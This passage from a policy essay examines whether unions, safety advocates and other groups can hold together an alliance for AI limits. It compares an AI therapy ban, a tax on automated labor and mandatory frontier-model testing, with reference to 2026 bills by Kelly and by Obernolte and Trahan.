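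People who want a broader movement have a reply to Leicht's worry about taking sides. If teachers, pastors, parents, Sanders and Bannon all want limits on AI, opponents can't easily dismiss the cause as a project of one party or union. A broad movement can also make inaction politically riskier, even if its members disagree about what to do. Mills Rodrigo thinks American labor is missing this opportunity and will keep missing it unless unions agree among themselves or the federation goes against some of its most powerful members.

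However, a movement this broad has trouble agreeing on a bill. Its members can all support human control of AI, but when someone drafts a law, the electricians will want data centers, Bannon will want to cut off China, and Garcia will want rules about children. A legislator can then choose whichever demand burdens the industry least and claim to have responded to the movement.

### Three proposals compared

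Therapists would gain most from a national ban on AI therapy like those in Illinois and Nevada, because they would face less competition. The ban would also satisfy people who find AI therapy repugnant. Once it passed, therapists' associations would have little professional reason to keep spending money on AI policy.

The ban on AI therapy would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because a developer could train the same model and sell it for everything else. Regulators might gain some experience of enforcing rules on AI companies. Legislators might learn that such rules are popular, but they might also feel that they had now dealt with AI.

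Public attitudes could weaken the alliance by causing it to lose its most sympathetic members first. Legislators can most easily protect the workers the public least wants AI to replace, so therapists, nurses and teachers have the best chance of getting their own laws and leaving. Office workers and programmers would have to stay because they are less likely to get such laws. Nobody has yet followed an AI coalition for long enough to test this prediction. Members might also stay if they expected their protections to expire or be bypassed.

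**A tax on automated labor.** This would charge an employer when AI does work that people used to do. Suppose an insurer pays 200 clerks $60,000 each, or $12 million a year, and could replace them with AI for $3 million. A tax of 10% of the lost wages would cost $1.2 million, and the insurer would still save $7.8 million. The tax would have to exceed 75% of the lost wages before keeping the clerks became cheaper:

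(12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75

A low tax would therefore mostly raise money, while a very high one would work like a ban. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act is closer to a low tax, although it would charge the companies that benefit most from AI instead of taxing them for each worker they replace. The money would go into a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The leaders of the Teamsters and the AFT praised the bill in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which describes support for job training and a stronger safety net.

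Displaced workers would gain, and construction unions would have no obvious reason to object. Unions that mainly care about their members' income might then leave the alliance. They might even become less willing to slow AI, because the fund would receive more money when AI companies did well.

Neither tax distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, which is a weakness for safety. An employer would owe the same tax on simple filing software as on a model that could attack a power grid, if both replaced the same number of clerks. A developer that used AI to speed up its own research without laying anyone off would pay nothing under a tax on lost wages, even though faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Governments could make either tax more useful for safety by spending some of the revenue on testing.

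**Mandatory testing of frontier models**, the most capable ones available, addresses catastrophic risk directly. How much it helps depends on what happens after a model fails. If the developer only has to publish the result, the public learns about the danger but still faces it. If regulators can delay or forbid the release, developers have a strong reason to fix the problem first. Even then, tests can miss dangers, and a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

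Workers who joined a safety coalition would gain the same protection from catastrophe as everyone else, but nothing specific to their jobs. A model that passed every safety test could replace as many clerks as one that hadn't been tested. It might arrive a few months later, but that matters little to someone twenty years from retirement. Safety advocates would be the members most likely to leave the coalition once they had won, and unions have reason to suspect this.

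In June 2026, labor unions and one AI safety group found themselves opposing the same draft bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework for AI that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates were among those who strongly opposed the draft, and the safety group found it too weak. A draft with stricter audits and the same freeze on state laws would have been a much harder test of the alliance, because safety advocates could have gained from the audits while unions stood to lose from the freeze.

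Unions and safety advocates could reduce this risk by demanding a single bill that combined strict testing with protection for workers, so that neither group could win its part and then abandon the other. But a combined bill would also give the AI industry, employers and opponents of new taxes a reason to work together against it. Construction unions would probably support the bill only if it left them free to build data centers.
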